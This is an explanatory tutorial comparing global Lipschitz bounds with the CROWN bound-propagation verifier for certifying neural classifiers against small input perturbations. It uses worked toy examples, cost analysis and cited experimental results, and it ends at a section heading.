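# Lipschitz bounds and CROWN for certifying neural classifiers: speed against tightness

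## What does it mean to certify a classifier's prediction?

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning concerned with proving how a trained classifier behaves when its input changes slightly. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to see or hear the difference, but enough to change the classifier's prediction. Researchers have found them for many trained networks. Many proposed defences worked against the attacks known at the time but failed when researchers searched harder for adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this record with a certificate, which guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's prediction.

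There are several ways to certify a prediction, and two of them, global Lipschitz bounds and CROWN, differ greatly in how much computation they need. A global Lipschitz bound is a single number that limits how fast the network's scores can change anywhere. It certifies an input if the winning score's lead is too large for a perturbation of the given size to erase at that rate. CROWN, a verification algorithm from 2018, encloses the network between linear functions near one particular input, and certifies that input if the lower function keeps the winner ahead throughout that neighbourhood. Both methods address the same minimisation problem, which is to find the winner's smallest lead over all perturbations up to the given size.

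### Scores and margins

A feed-forward network passes its input, a vector x of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each entry z of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry with its activation is a neuron, which is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The last layer applies no ReLU and outputs one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

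The margin f_y(x) − f_j(x) is the score of the predicted class y minus the score of another class j. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins at every input, and the prediction does not change as long as all nine stay above zero.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It is a network with three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of its two inputs, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If the network's output is the score of class A, and class B has a constant score of 1, then at the input (2, 2) class A scores 2 and the network predicts A with a margin of 1.

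### Perturbation balls

To say that an input has changed "slightly", we need a way to measure the change. The perturbation ball around an input is the set of all inputs within a radius r of it, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. In two dimensions, an ℓ2 ball is a disc and an ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes.

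The corners of an ℓ∞ ball (a square in two dimensions) extend beyond the ℓ2 ball of the same radius (a disc), and in high dimensions they extend far beyond it. At a corner of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, all d coordinates have changed by r, so the corner lies at ℓ2 distance r√d from the centre. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, a radius of 8/255 is eight steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by eight steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by eight steps at once.

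A certified radius means little without its norm. The ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball also covers the ℓ2 ball. But an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, where d is the input dimension.

### The minimum margin, and lower bounds on it

The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states verification as the optimisation problem of finding, for each rival class, the smallest margin in the perturbation ball. If all these minimums are above zero, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

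We can find the toy classifier's minimum margin by inspection. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (2, 2), the worst input is (1.5, 1.5), where the margin is 0.5. Over the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, an attacker can lower both coordinates by only 0.35, so the minimum margin is about 0.65. The prediction stays the same under any perturbation with ℓ∞ norm below 1 or ℓ2 norm below √2 (about 1.41).

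For a network of realistic size, the true minimum is impractical to compute exactly, so a verifier computes a lower bound, a number that provably does not exceed it. A lower bound above zero is enough to certify the prediction. For example, a bound of 0.2 proves that the minimum is positive, and the guarantee is the same even if the true minimum is 0.5.

Now suppose a cruder method, run on the same toy problem, proves only that the minimum margin is at least −0.3. This bound is correct, but it doesn't certify the prediction because it doesn't rule out a negative margin, even though the margin is never actually negative. A failed proof can therefore mean that the ball contains an adversarial example or that the bound is too loose. Showing that an input is vulnerable requires finding a perturbed input in the ball that changes the prediction.

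A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" even for a robust input. The annual competition for verifiers penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Even a sound verifier's proofs concern exact real-number arithmetic, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that they may not hold in the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network.

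A certificate also does not show whether the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Why not compute the minimum exactly?

ReLU neurons make exact certification hard. If every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear function plus a constant, and minimising that over an ℓ∞ ball is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a complete verifier that avoids checking most of these patterns. They tested it on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns per network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness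 for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex could take a few hours for a single input on these networks. Image classifiers in later experiments have tens of thousands of neurons.

Better engineering has moved this limit but probably won't remove it. Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints (such as those defining an ℓ∞ ball) leads to an output that satisfies others, such as a rival class scoring at least as high as the predicted one. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in their proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with just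 one layer, though it becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, enumerating a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible verification method in the worst case. They also showed that the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard to compute, so the Lipschitz approach has no fast exact version either. Weng and colleagues proved that even good approximation is hard for the ℓ1 norm.

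A Lipschitz certificate usually uses the layer-product bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers to get an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. CROWN uses linear relaxation, which bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Both methods are sound but incomplete. Some later members of the CROWN family add a search over cases, which can make them complete given enough time.

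### Certified accuracy and its upper limit

A certificate covers a single input, so comparing methods requires summarizing results over many inputs. Certified accuracy at radius r, which some papers call verified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at that radius. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and robust at that radius, whether or not the verifier can prove it.

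An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a point in the perturbation ball and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the margin, moving back to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds an input with a different prediction, the original is not robust. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because PGD may have missed such an input. The upper bound is therefore the share of inputs that are correctly classified and that PGD fails to break, and certified accuracy cannot exceed it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports this share alongside certified accuracy for this reason, and the practice is now common.

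In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons to keep its layer-product bound small, then tested it on 200 images against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 8/255. PGD failed to break 145 of the images (72.5%), and the layer-product bound certified 95 (47.5%). These results bracket the number of robust images between 95 and 145, leaving 50 images whose robustness is unknown.

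A tighter verifier narrows the gap by certifying more images. SDP-CROWN, a member of the CROWN family designed for the ℓ2 norm, certified 127 of the same 200 images for the same network, leaving only 18 in doubt. At least 32 images that the layer-product bound failed to certify are therefore robust.

### Three kinds of cost, three kinds of tightness

"Slower but tighter" is the usual summary of CROWN against Lipschitz bounds, and both adjectives are ambiguous.

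Some certification methods do most of their computation once per model, while others repeat it for every input. In the experiment above, the layer-product bound took 1.2 seconds to compute. After that, each image needs only one ordinary pass through the network to obtain its scores, and a little arithmetic. SDP-CROWN averaged 73 seconds per image, or about four hours for 200 images. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the 1.2 seconds is spent only once, however many images are certified.

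Which method is faster can depend on the number of images, because a Lipschitz constant is computed once per network, while SDP-CROWN runs on each image. Chiu and colleagues also tried LipSDP, a more computationally demanding way to estimate a Lipschitz constant. On another of their networks, LipSDP took 1.9 hours in total, while SDP-CROWN took 25 seconds per image. At those rates, SDP-CROWN takes less total time for a hundred images, but LipSDP takes less once there are more than about 270.

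Neither set of timings includes the extra work in training. One can run CROWN on a network without retraining it, though the result may be poor. A useful Lipschitz certificate generally requires a Lipschitz-regularised network, which is one trained or built to have a small Lipschitz bound, and Chiu and colleagues retrained all of their models this way before making any comparisons. Whether to count this work against the Lipschitz method depends on whether one would have trained the network that way anyway.

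In its basic sense, tightness is how close the proved lower bound comes to the true minimum margin for one input and one ball. If the minimum is 0.5, a bound of 0.4 is tighter than a bound of 0.2, but both are positive, so both certify the input. Improving a bound from −30 to −3 may be a great technical advance, but it still doesn't certify the input.

People also call a method tight when it certifies a large radius, which is the radius at which the bound on the margin falls to zero as the ball grows. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a tighter method gets closer to that distance. A method with the better margin bound at a small radius can still certify a smaller radius than another method, because its bound may fall faster and reach zero first.

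Most published tables use a third measure, certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which counts the inputs whose bound is above zero, regardless of how far above. The count can rise a lot after a small improvement in the bounds if many inputs were just below zero, or stay the same after a large one. At radius zero both methods reproduce the network's ordinary accuracy, and at a large enough radius both certify nothing, so they can differ only in between. Chiu and colleagues add that the methods are worth comparing only at radii where PGD has not already driven the margin below zero, because the prediction is not robust beyond that point.

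## How does a global Lipschitz bound certify a prediction?

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than K·r. For a function of one variable, K is the steepest slope of the graph. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, contrast tanh, an S-shaped function of limited slope, with the exponential function, which has no Lipschitz constant because it gets steeper without limit.

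The certificate comes from applying this definition to a margin. Suppose that at an input x the predicted class leads a rival by a margin m, and that this margin, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant K. A perturbation δ lowers the margin by at most K‖δ‖, so

margin at x + δ ≥ m − K‖δ‖.

Over a perturbation ball of radius r, the margin is therefore at least m − Kr, which is positive whenever r < m/K. If this condition holds for every rival class, no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. The argument works in any norm, provided that K and r are measured in the same norm. It also works with an upper bound in place of K, which is usually all we have for a real network, but the certified radius is then smaller.

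The toy network scores class A by the larger of its two inputs and class B by a constant 1. Its margin has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving the input by r changes the larger coordinate by at most r. At (2, 2) the margin is 1, so the certificate covers an ℓ2 radius of 1. The true radius is √2, because an attacker has to lower both coordinates to 1, and along the shortest path the margin falls by only 1/√2 per unit of distance.

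### One constant for all classes, or one for each pair

There are two common ways to get from the network's weights to a Lipschitz constant for the margin. The simpler one starts with a constant L for the whole vector of scores, so a perturbation δ moves that vector by at most L‖δ‖ in Euclidean length. A given margin depends on only two of the scores. The squares of their changes add up to at most L²‖δ‖², so the margin shrinks most when the winner's score drops by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖.

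Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below m/(√2·L) changes the prediction, where m is the margin between the top score and the runner-up. The other classes need no separate check, because the same constant applies to them and their scores are lower. Under the ℓ∞ norm, L limits the change in each score separately, so a perturbation δ can lower the top score and raise another by up to L‖δ‖ each, and the divisor becomes 2L. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives the formula for other norms.

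The tighter form uses the structure of the last layer. That layer computes the score of class j as w_j · h(x) + b_j, where h(x) is the vector that enters the layer, w_j is the row of weights for class j, and b_j is a bias. The margin between classes y and j is then (w_y − w_j) · h(x) plus a fixed number. If L_h bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, the constant of this margin is at most

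K_yj = ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · L_h.

This is never worse than the √2 form built from the same L_h, because the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix has norm at most √2 times the matrix's spectral norm. It can be much better. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally and leaves every margin unchanged, but it could make the spectral norm far larger. The difference between two rows stays the same because the added vector cancels.

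When each pair of classes has its own Lipschitz constant (45 constants for ten classes), the runner-up does not always determine the certified radius. A class that trails by 2 with a constant of 4 gives a radius of 0.5, while a class that trails by 3 with a constant of 10 gives only 0.3. The certified radius is therefore the smallest ratio of margin to constant across all the other classes.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* builds this check into the network. For a chosen radius r, it adds an output equal to the highest value of f_j(x) + K_yj·r among the rival classes j. If the predicted class still scores highest, the prediction is provably robust at radius r. Otherwise, the network abstains.

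### The layer-product bound

Both forms need an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of all or most of a network. The standard way to get one is to multiply together upper bounds on the constants of the individual layers. If one layer has constant A and the next has constant B, an input change of size r becomes a change of at most A·r after the first layer and at most A·B·r after the second.

A ReLU has a constant of 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Biases drop out, because they shift both inputs equally. A weight matrix W turns a change δ into Wδ, and its spectral norm, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a network with k weight matrices this gives

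L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_k‖₂.

The same reasoning works in other norms, but each matrix must be measured differently. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the ℓ∞ constant of a layer as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the ℓ1 constant as the largest such sum in any column. These are easier to compute than a spectral norm. But *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports that the product of the layer constants is loose in the ℓ∞ norm, and uses only ℓ2 in its experiments.

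Tsuzuku and colleagues give rules for two other ways of joining layers. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the constant of the result is at most the sum of the branches' constants. When it places the outputs side by side, the ℓ2 constant is at most the square root of the sum of the squares of the branches' constants. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so if those layers have constant L, the block has a constant of at most 1 + L. These bounds multiply from block to block, so the total can grow quickly with depth. Sixteen residual blocks whose inner layers all have a constant of 1 give a bound of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

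### Power iteration

Computing the spectral norm of a large matrix W exactly takes a lot of computation, so in practice people estimate it with power iteration. This method starts with a random vector u, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns u closer to the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wu approaches the spectral norm.

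The first layer of the toy network is small enough to do this by hand. Its three neurons receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Starting from u = (1, 0), the successive estimates are 1, 1.732, 1.844 and 1.848. The exact value, √(2 + √2), is also 1.848 to three decimals. In the last layer, the row for class A is (1, 1, −1), with length √3, and the row for class B is all zeros. The pairwise bound is therefore 1.848 × √3 ≈ 3.2, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1/3.2 ≈ 0.31 at (2, 2). The √2 form gives 0.22. Both radii are valid but well below the radius of 1 that the exact constant would give.

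According to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the matrix's two largest singular values, so convergence is slow when the two are close. The estimates approach the true value from below, so one has to run the iteration to convergence before treating the result as an upper bound.

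Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights (a kernel) across an image, are also linear, but their matrices are enormous. A layer that turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 64 maps of the same size has only 1,728 weights if its kernels cover 3 × 3 pixels. Written out as a matrix, it has about 200 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Power iteration can avoid building this matrix because it only needs the result of multiplying a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compute this result with automatic differentiation, which deep learning software already uses to compute gradients. If f is the layer and W is its matrix, the gradient of ½‖f(u) − f(0)‖² with respect to u is WᵀWu. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the same method.

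Rearranging the kernel's weights into a small matrix and taking its spectral norm can underestimate the layer's Lipschitz constant, because the kernel covers the same pixel at several positions. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the true constant can be larger by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of those positions. Multiplying the matrix's norm by √n gives a valid bound, but a looser one than power iteration on the layer itself gives.

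### What certification costs

After computing the spectral norms once, a user can certify each input with the forward pass already needed for the prediction, plus a subtraction and a division for each rival class. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds on a single graphics card.

The ratio m/K is the certified radius, so a single pass over a test set gives certified accuracy at every radius. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the fraction of test inputs that are correctly classified and have m/K above that radius. A verifier that takes the radius as an input and returns "proved" or "unknown" has to run again for each new radius. Finding the largest radius it can prove for an input requires a search, for example by repeatedly halving an interval.

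The same constant K applies to every input and every radius, so the method takes little compute. This is also its main weakness, because K must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including at inputs that look nothing like an image. A flat region around an input therefore doesn't increase its certified radius.

### The exact constant, and a usable bound

The true Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the layer-product bound, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Each on/off pattern that some input produces has its own spectral norm, and the network's constant is the largest of these. As with exact verification, the difficulty is the number of patterns. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that also rules out efficient approximation, under a standard assumption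 in complexity theory.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they also computed a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. The bounds are between 2.75 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and between 3.12 and 4 for the three dense layers. Multiplying them gives a layer-product bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. With that constant, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.000009. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is over 400 times smaller than one brightness step in a single colour value of a single pixel.

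Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, and they suggested penalising the bounds during training.

Tsuzuku and colleagues made the certificate usable five years later by training the network for it. Their method adds √2·c·L to the scores of all the wrong classes during training, so the correct class must outscore them by enough to certify the prediction at radius c. On a small network for images of 28 × 28 pixels, the median certified ℓ2 radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after theirs. The second radius is slightly larger than 0.97, the median size of the adversarial perturbations that an attack found for the ordinarily trained network.

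Results on a larger network were more modest. For a 16-layer residual network that reads house numbers in photographs, more than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% with ordinary weight decay.

### Which networks have a finite constant

The method works for most standard parts of an image classifier, including dense and convolutional layers and average pooling, which is linear. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the windows don't overlap. If they do, one value can be the largest in several windows, so Tsuzuku and colleagues give a bound of √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share a value. Batch normalisation is also linear once training ends, because it then rescales each channel by a fixed factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues found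 that the training penalty is ineffective if it leaves out batch normalisation, because the scaling factors can grow and cancel the limits on the weights.

Activation functions other than ReLU need some care. Luo and colleagues corrected the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant from 1, which earlier work had used, to 1/4. The old value was safe but made the bound four times looser per layer. Underestimating a constant is more serious because it can lead to false certificates. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so assuming 1 in a network with twelve GELU layers would understate the bound by a factor of about 4.3.

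Some layers have a Lipschitz constant that is finite but too large to help. Szegedy and colleagues bound the constant of a normalisation layer that divides a vector x by (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Their bound is ε^(−γ), which is about 316 for a single layer when ε = 0.00001 and γ = ½.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention, the central component of the transformer, has no finite global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, because its rate of change is unbounded. An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of the whole sequence (after some linear maps). The weights come from the dot products between the vectors, which a softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to 1.

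Their argument is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. If one element of the sequence is 0, all of its dot products are 0, so it gives every element equal weight and its output is their average. Moving that element slightly away from 0 shifts weight towards the elements on one side, and the further apart the elements are, the more the output changes. For the sequence 0, s, −s, with the layer's weights set to 1, the output for the first element changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 when s is 10 and about 6,667 when s is 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

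There are two ways around this. One is to restrict the inputs to a bounded range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, where the constant is finite. The known bounds are still large. Luo and colleagues quote one that grows with the square of the input's size and contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the length of the sequence. For a sequence of 200 vectors, that factor is about 40,000. The other way is to change the layer. Kim and colleagues replace the dot products with negative squared distances and make two of the layer's weight matrices equal. This gives a finite constant over the whole input space, though their ℓ2 bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. To certify a standard transformer with a layer-product bound, one would have to prove that the inputs to every attention layer stay within a known range.

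## How does CROWN certify a prediction?

For each input, CROWN finds a linear function that stays below the margin throughout the perturbation ball, whereas a global Lipschitz bound uses one slope for the whole input space. The function's minimum over the ball has a simple formula and is CROWN's lower bound on the margin. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the algorithm in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Readers may also see it called DeepPoly, which LeCates and Wu (2026) treat as an equivalent analysis in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

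Apart from its biases, a network is linear except at its activation functions. CROWN's linear relaxation therefore only needs straight lines that bound each ReLU over the values its neuron can receive while the input stays in the ball. CROWN first finds those values.

### Intervals and lines

A neuron in the first hidden layer receives w·x + b, where w is its row of weights and b its bias. As x moves through a ball of radius r around x₀, this number takes every value in the interval

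w·x₀ + b ± r‖w‖_q,

which is the neuron's pre-activation interval. Here ‖w‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is the sum of the absolute weights, because an attacker can shift every coordinate by r in whichever direction helps. For ℓ2 perturbations it is the Euclidean length of w, because the attacker does best by moving straight along w or against it. For ℓ1 perturbations it is the largest absolute weight.

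The three neurons of the toy network receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (2, 2), these inputs lie in [−1, 1], [1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, −1.5].

Write l and u for the lower and upper ends of an interval. If l is at least zero, the neuron is on throughout the ball and its output equals its input. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always off and its output is zero. Neither case needs any approximation. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and for every z in its interval CROWN uses

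az ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. It lies above the graph because the graph bends upwards. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, so it never rises above the ReLU. In the toy network, only the first neuron is unstable. Its chord is (z + 1)/2, which is exact at both ends of the interval and too high by 0.5 at z = 0.

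### The backward pass

To bound a margin from below, CROWN works backward from the output to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. CROWN replaces each ReLU output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative. This never increases the sum, so the result is a linear function of the layer's pre-activations that never exceeds the margin.

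The pre-activations are in turn weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes those sums, which gives a new set of coefficients, and then replaces the previous layer's ReLUs in the same way. Suppose c is the row of coefficients on one layer's ReLU outputs, s is the row of slopes chosen by sign, and W is that layer's weight matrix. The coefficients one layer further back are

(c ⊙ s)W,

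where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The biases and the intercepts of the chords go into a running constant.

At the input, this process ends with a row of coefficients v and a constant t such that the margin is at least v·x + t for every x in the ball. The smallest value of that function over an ℓp ball of radius r is

v·x₀ + t − r‖v‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Computing this bound takes no optimisation solver, only matrix products and one norm.

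The formula resembles the Lipschitz certificate m − Kr, since both subtract the radius times a slope from a value at the centre. CROWN's slope ‖v‖_q comes from a linear bound that only has to hold inside one ball, so it can be much smaller than K. But the Lipschitz certificate starts from the true margin m, while CROWN starts from v·x₀ + t, which is lower than m if the lines differ from the ReLUs at the centre.

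In the toy network, the margin of class A over class B is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1.

Around (2, 2), the second neuron is always on and the third is always off. The first has a positive coefficient, so CROWN uses its lower line. With a = 1, the sum simplifies to x₁ − 1, which equals 1 at the centre and has v = (1, 0). The bound over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 is therefore 0.5, which is the true minimum. The bound over the ℓ2 ball of the same radius is also 0.5, but the true minimum there is about 0.65. The layer-product bound, with its constant of 3.2, is −0.6 over that ℓ2 ball, so it does not certify the prediction.

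CROWN does less well at (0, 0), where class B leads by 1. The margin of B over A is the expression above with all its signs reversed. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25, all three neurons are unstable. The first two now have negative coefficients and get chords, while the third gets a lower line. With a = 1 again, the result is 0.625 − 0.5x₁ − x₂. The chords lower the bound at the centre by 0.375, and the perturbation lowers it by another 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The final bound is 0.25, compared with a true minimum of 0.75, but it is still positive and so certifies the prediction.

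Bounding the difference between the two scores directly is generally tighter than bounding each score separately and subtracting, because the two worst cases may occur at different inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights, as Weng and colleagues had done. Luna, the software LeCates and Wu describe, does this by adding a linear layer that computes the quantity to be bounded.

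### Choosing the lower line

Any a between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but the choice affects the bound. CROWN sets a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, which is (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2. The area is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 0 or a = 1.

Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm by Weng and colleagues, uses a = u/(u − l), the same slope as the chord, so the two lines are parallel. Weng and colleagues chose this slope for speed, because the upper and lower bounds on a neuron then share the same coefficients and differ only in their constants. Wong and Kolter independently arrived at the same layer-by-layer procedure in 2018, starting from the dual of a linear program. CROWN allows the two slopes to differ and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. On two large fully connected networks, CROWN's adaptive rule gave average certified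 radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's across the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The smallest area does not always give the best bound, though. In the ℓ2 example at (2, 2), the first neuron's interval is symmetric around zero, so every slope leaves the same area, and CROWN's rule picks a = 1. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ changes the lower function to (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. Its coefficient vector has length 0.71 instead of 1, so the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.65, which is exact. Slopes that leave the same area for one neuron can therefore give different bounds for the whole network. α-CROWN, a later variant, searches for the slopes that give the best final bound, as Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

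### Other activation functions

The backward pass works for any activation function that has a line above it and a line below it on each interval. Zhang and colleagues derived these lines for tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, whose S-shaped graphs curve upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the interval lies to the right of zero, the chord is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. If it lies to the left, the chord is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound.

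If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve again at a point to the right of zero, which a short binary search finds. If that point lies beyond the end of the interval, CROWN uses the chord instead. The lower line is the mirror image, starting from the right end. These steps added about 20% to the computation compared with ReLU networks. The original algorithm can also use quadratic bounds, but the result is then harder to minimise, and the problem stays convex only if one restricts the curvatures.

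Current software covers many more operations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists division, sine, GELU, softmax and the product of two variables among the operations that the α,β-CROWN verifier supports. A product xy, for example, lies between planes whose coefficients come from the ranges of x and y. Transformers use such products in dot-product attention, which has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Within a perturbation ball, however, every quantity in attention has a finite range, so CROWN can still bound it, though perhaps loosely.

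### Why CROWN is expensive

A single backward pass is fast. Li and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. Most of the time goes into computing the pre-activation intervals, because every hidden neuron after the first layer needs its own backward passes. The formula for the first layer doesn't apply to later layers, because their inputs have already passed through ReLUs. To get the interval of a neuron in the second layer, CROWN treats that neuron as the network's output and runs a backward pass from it, once for the lower end and once for the upper end. CROWN then uses the second layer's intervals to draw that layer's lines, which it needs to compute the third layer's intervals, and so on through the hidden layers.

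Suppose a network has m layers of n neurons each (m now counts layers and no longer denotes a margin). In a forward pass, each layer multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix, which takes n² multiplications, so the whole pass takes about mn². A backward pass from one neuron in layer k carries a row of coefficients through up to k matrices, which takes about kn². Layer k has n neurons, so its intervals take about kn³. Adding this up over all the layers gives

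n³(1 + 2 + … + m) ≈ m²n³/2,

or O(m²n³). Dividing by the mn² of a forward pass gives a ratio of order mn. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, mn is 4,096.

This ratio ignores constant factors, but counting multiplications directly gives a similar result. In a network with 1,024 inputs, three hidden layers of n = 1,024 neurons and ten output classes, a forward pass needs about 3n² multiplications, or 3 million. Computing each end of the intervals takes n³ multiplications for the second hidden layer and 2n³ for the third. Both ends together take 6n³, or 6.4 billion, which is about 2,000 times as many as a forward pass. The nine margins, which are all the user wants to know, account for less than half a percent of the work. Using Fast-Lin's parallel lines would roughly halve the total.

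Memory can limit CROWN before running time does. CROWN has to store the coefficients that connect one layer to another, and for two layers of 32,768 neurons (32 feature maps of 32 × 32) this is a matrix of about 1.1 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes in single precision. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that CROWN needed more than 12 gigabytes to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small convolutional network with four layers. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem, which is that graphics cards have no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutional layers together, so implementations at the time had to write the small kernels out as large matrices.

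A neuron that is certainly on or off needs no tighter interval, because its line is already exact. Luna therefore first estimates all the intervals quickly and roughly, then runs backward passes only for layers that still contain unstable neurons. The computation saved depends on the network and the radius. Lyu and colleagues report that over 95% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable, which would leave little to skip.

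### A new computation for every input and radius

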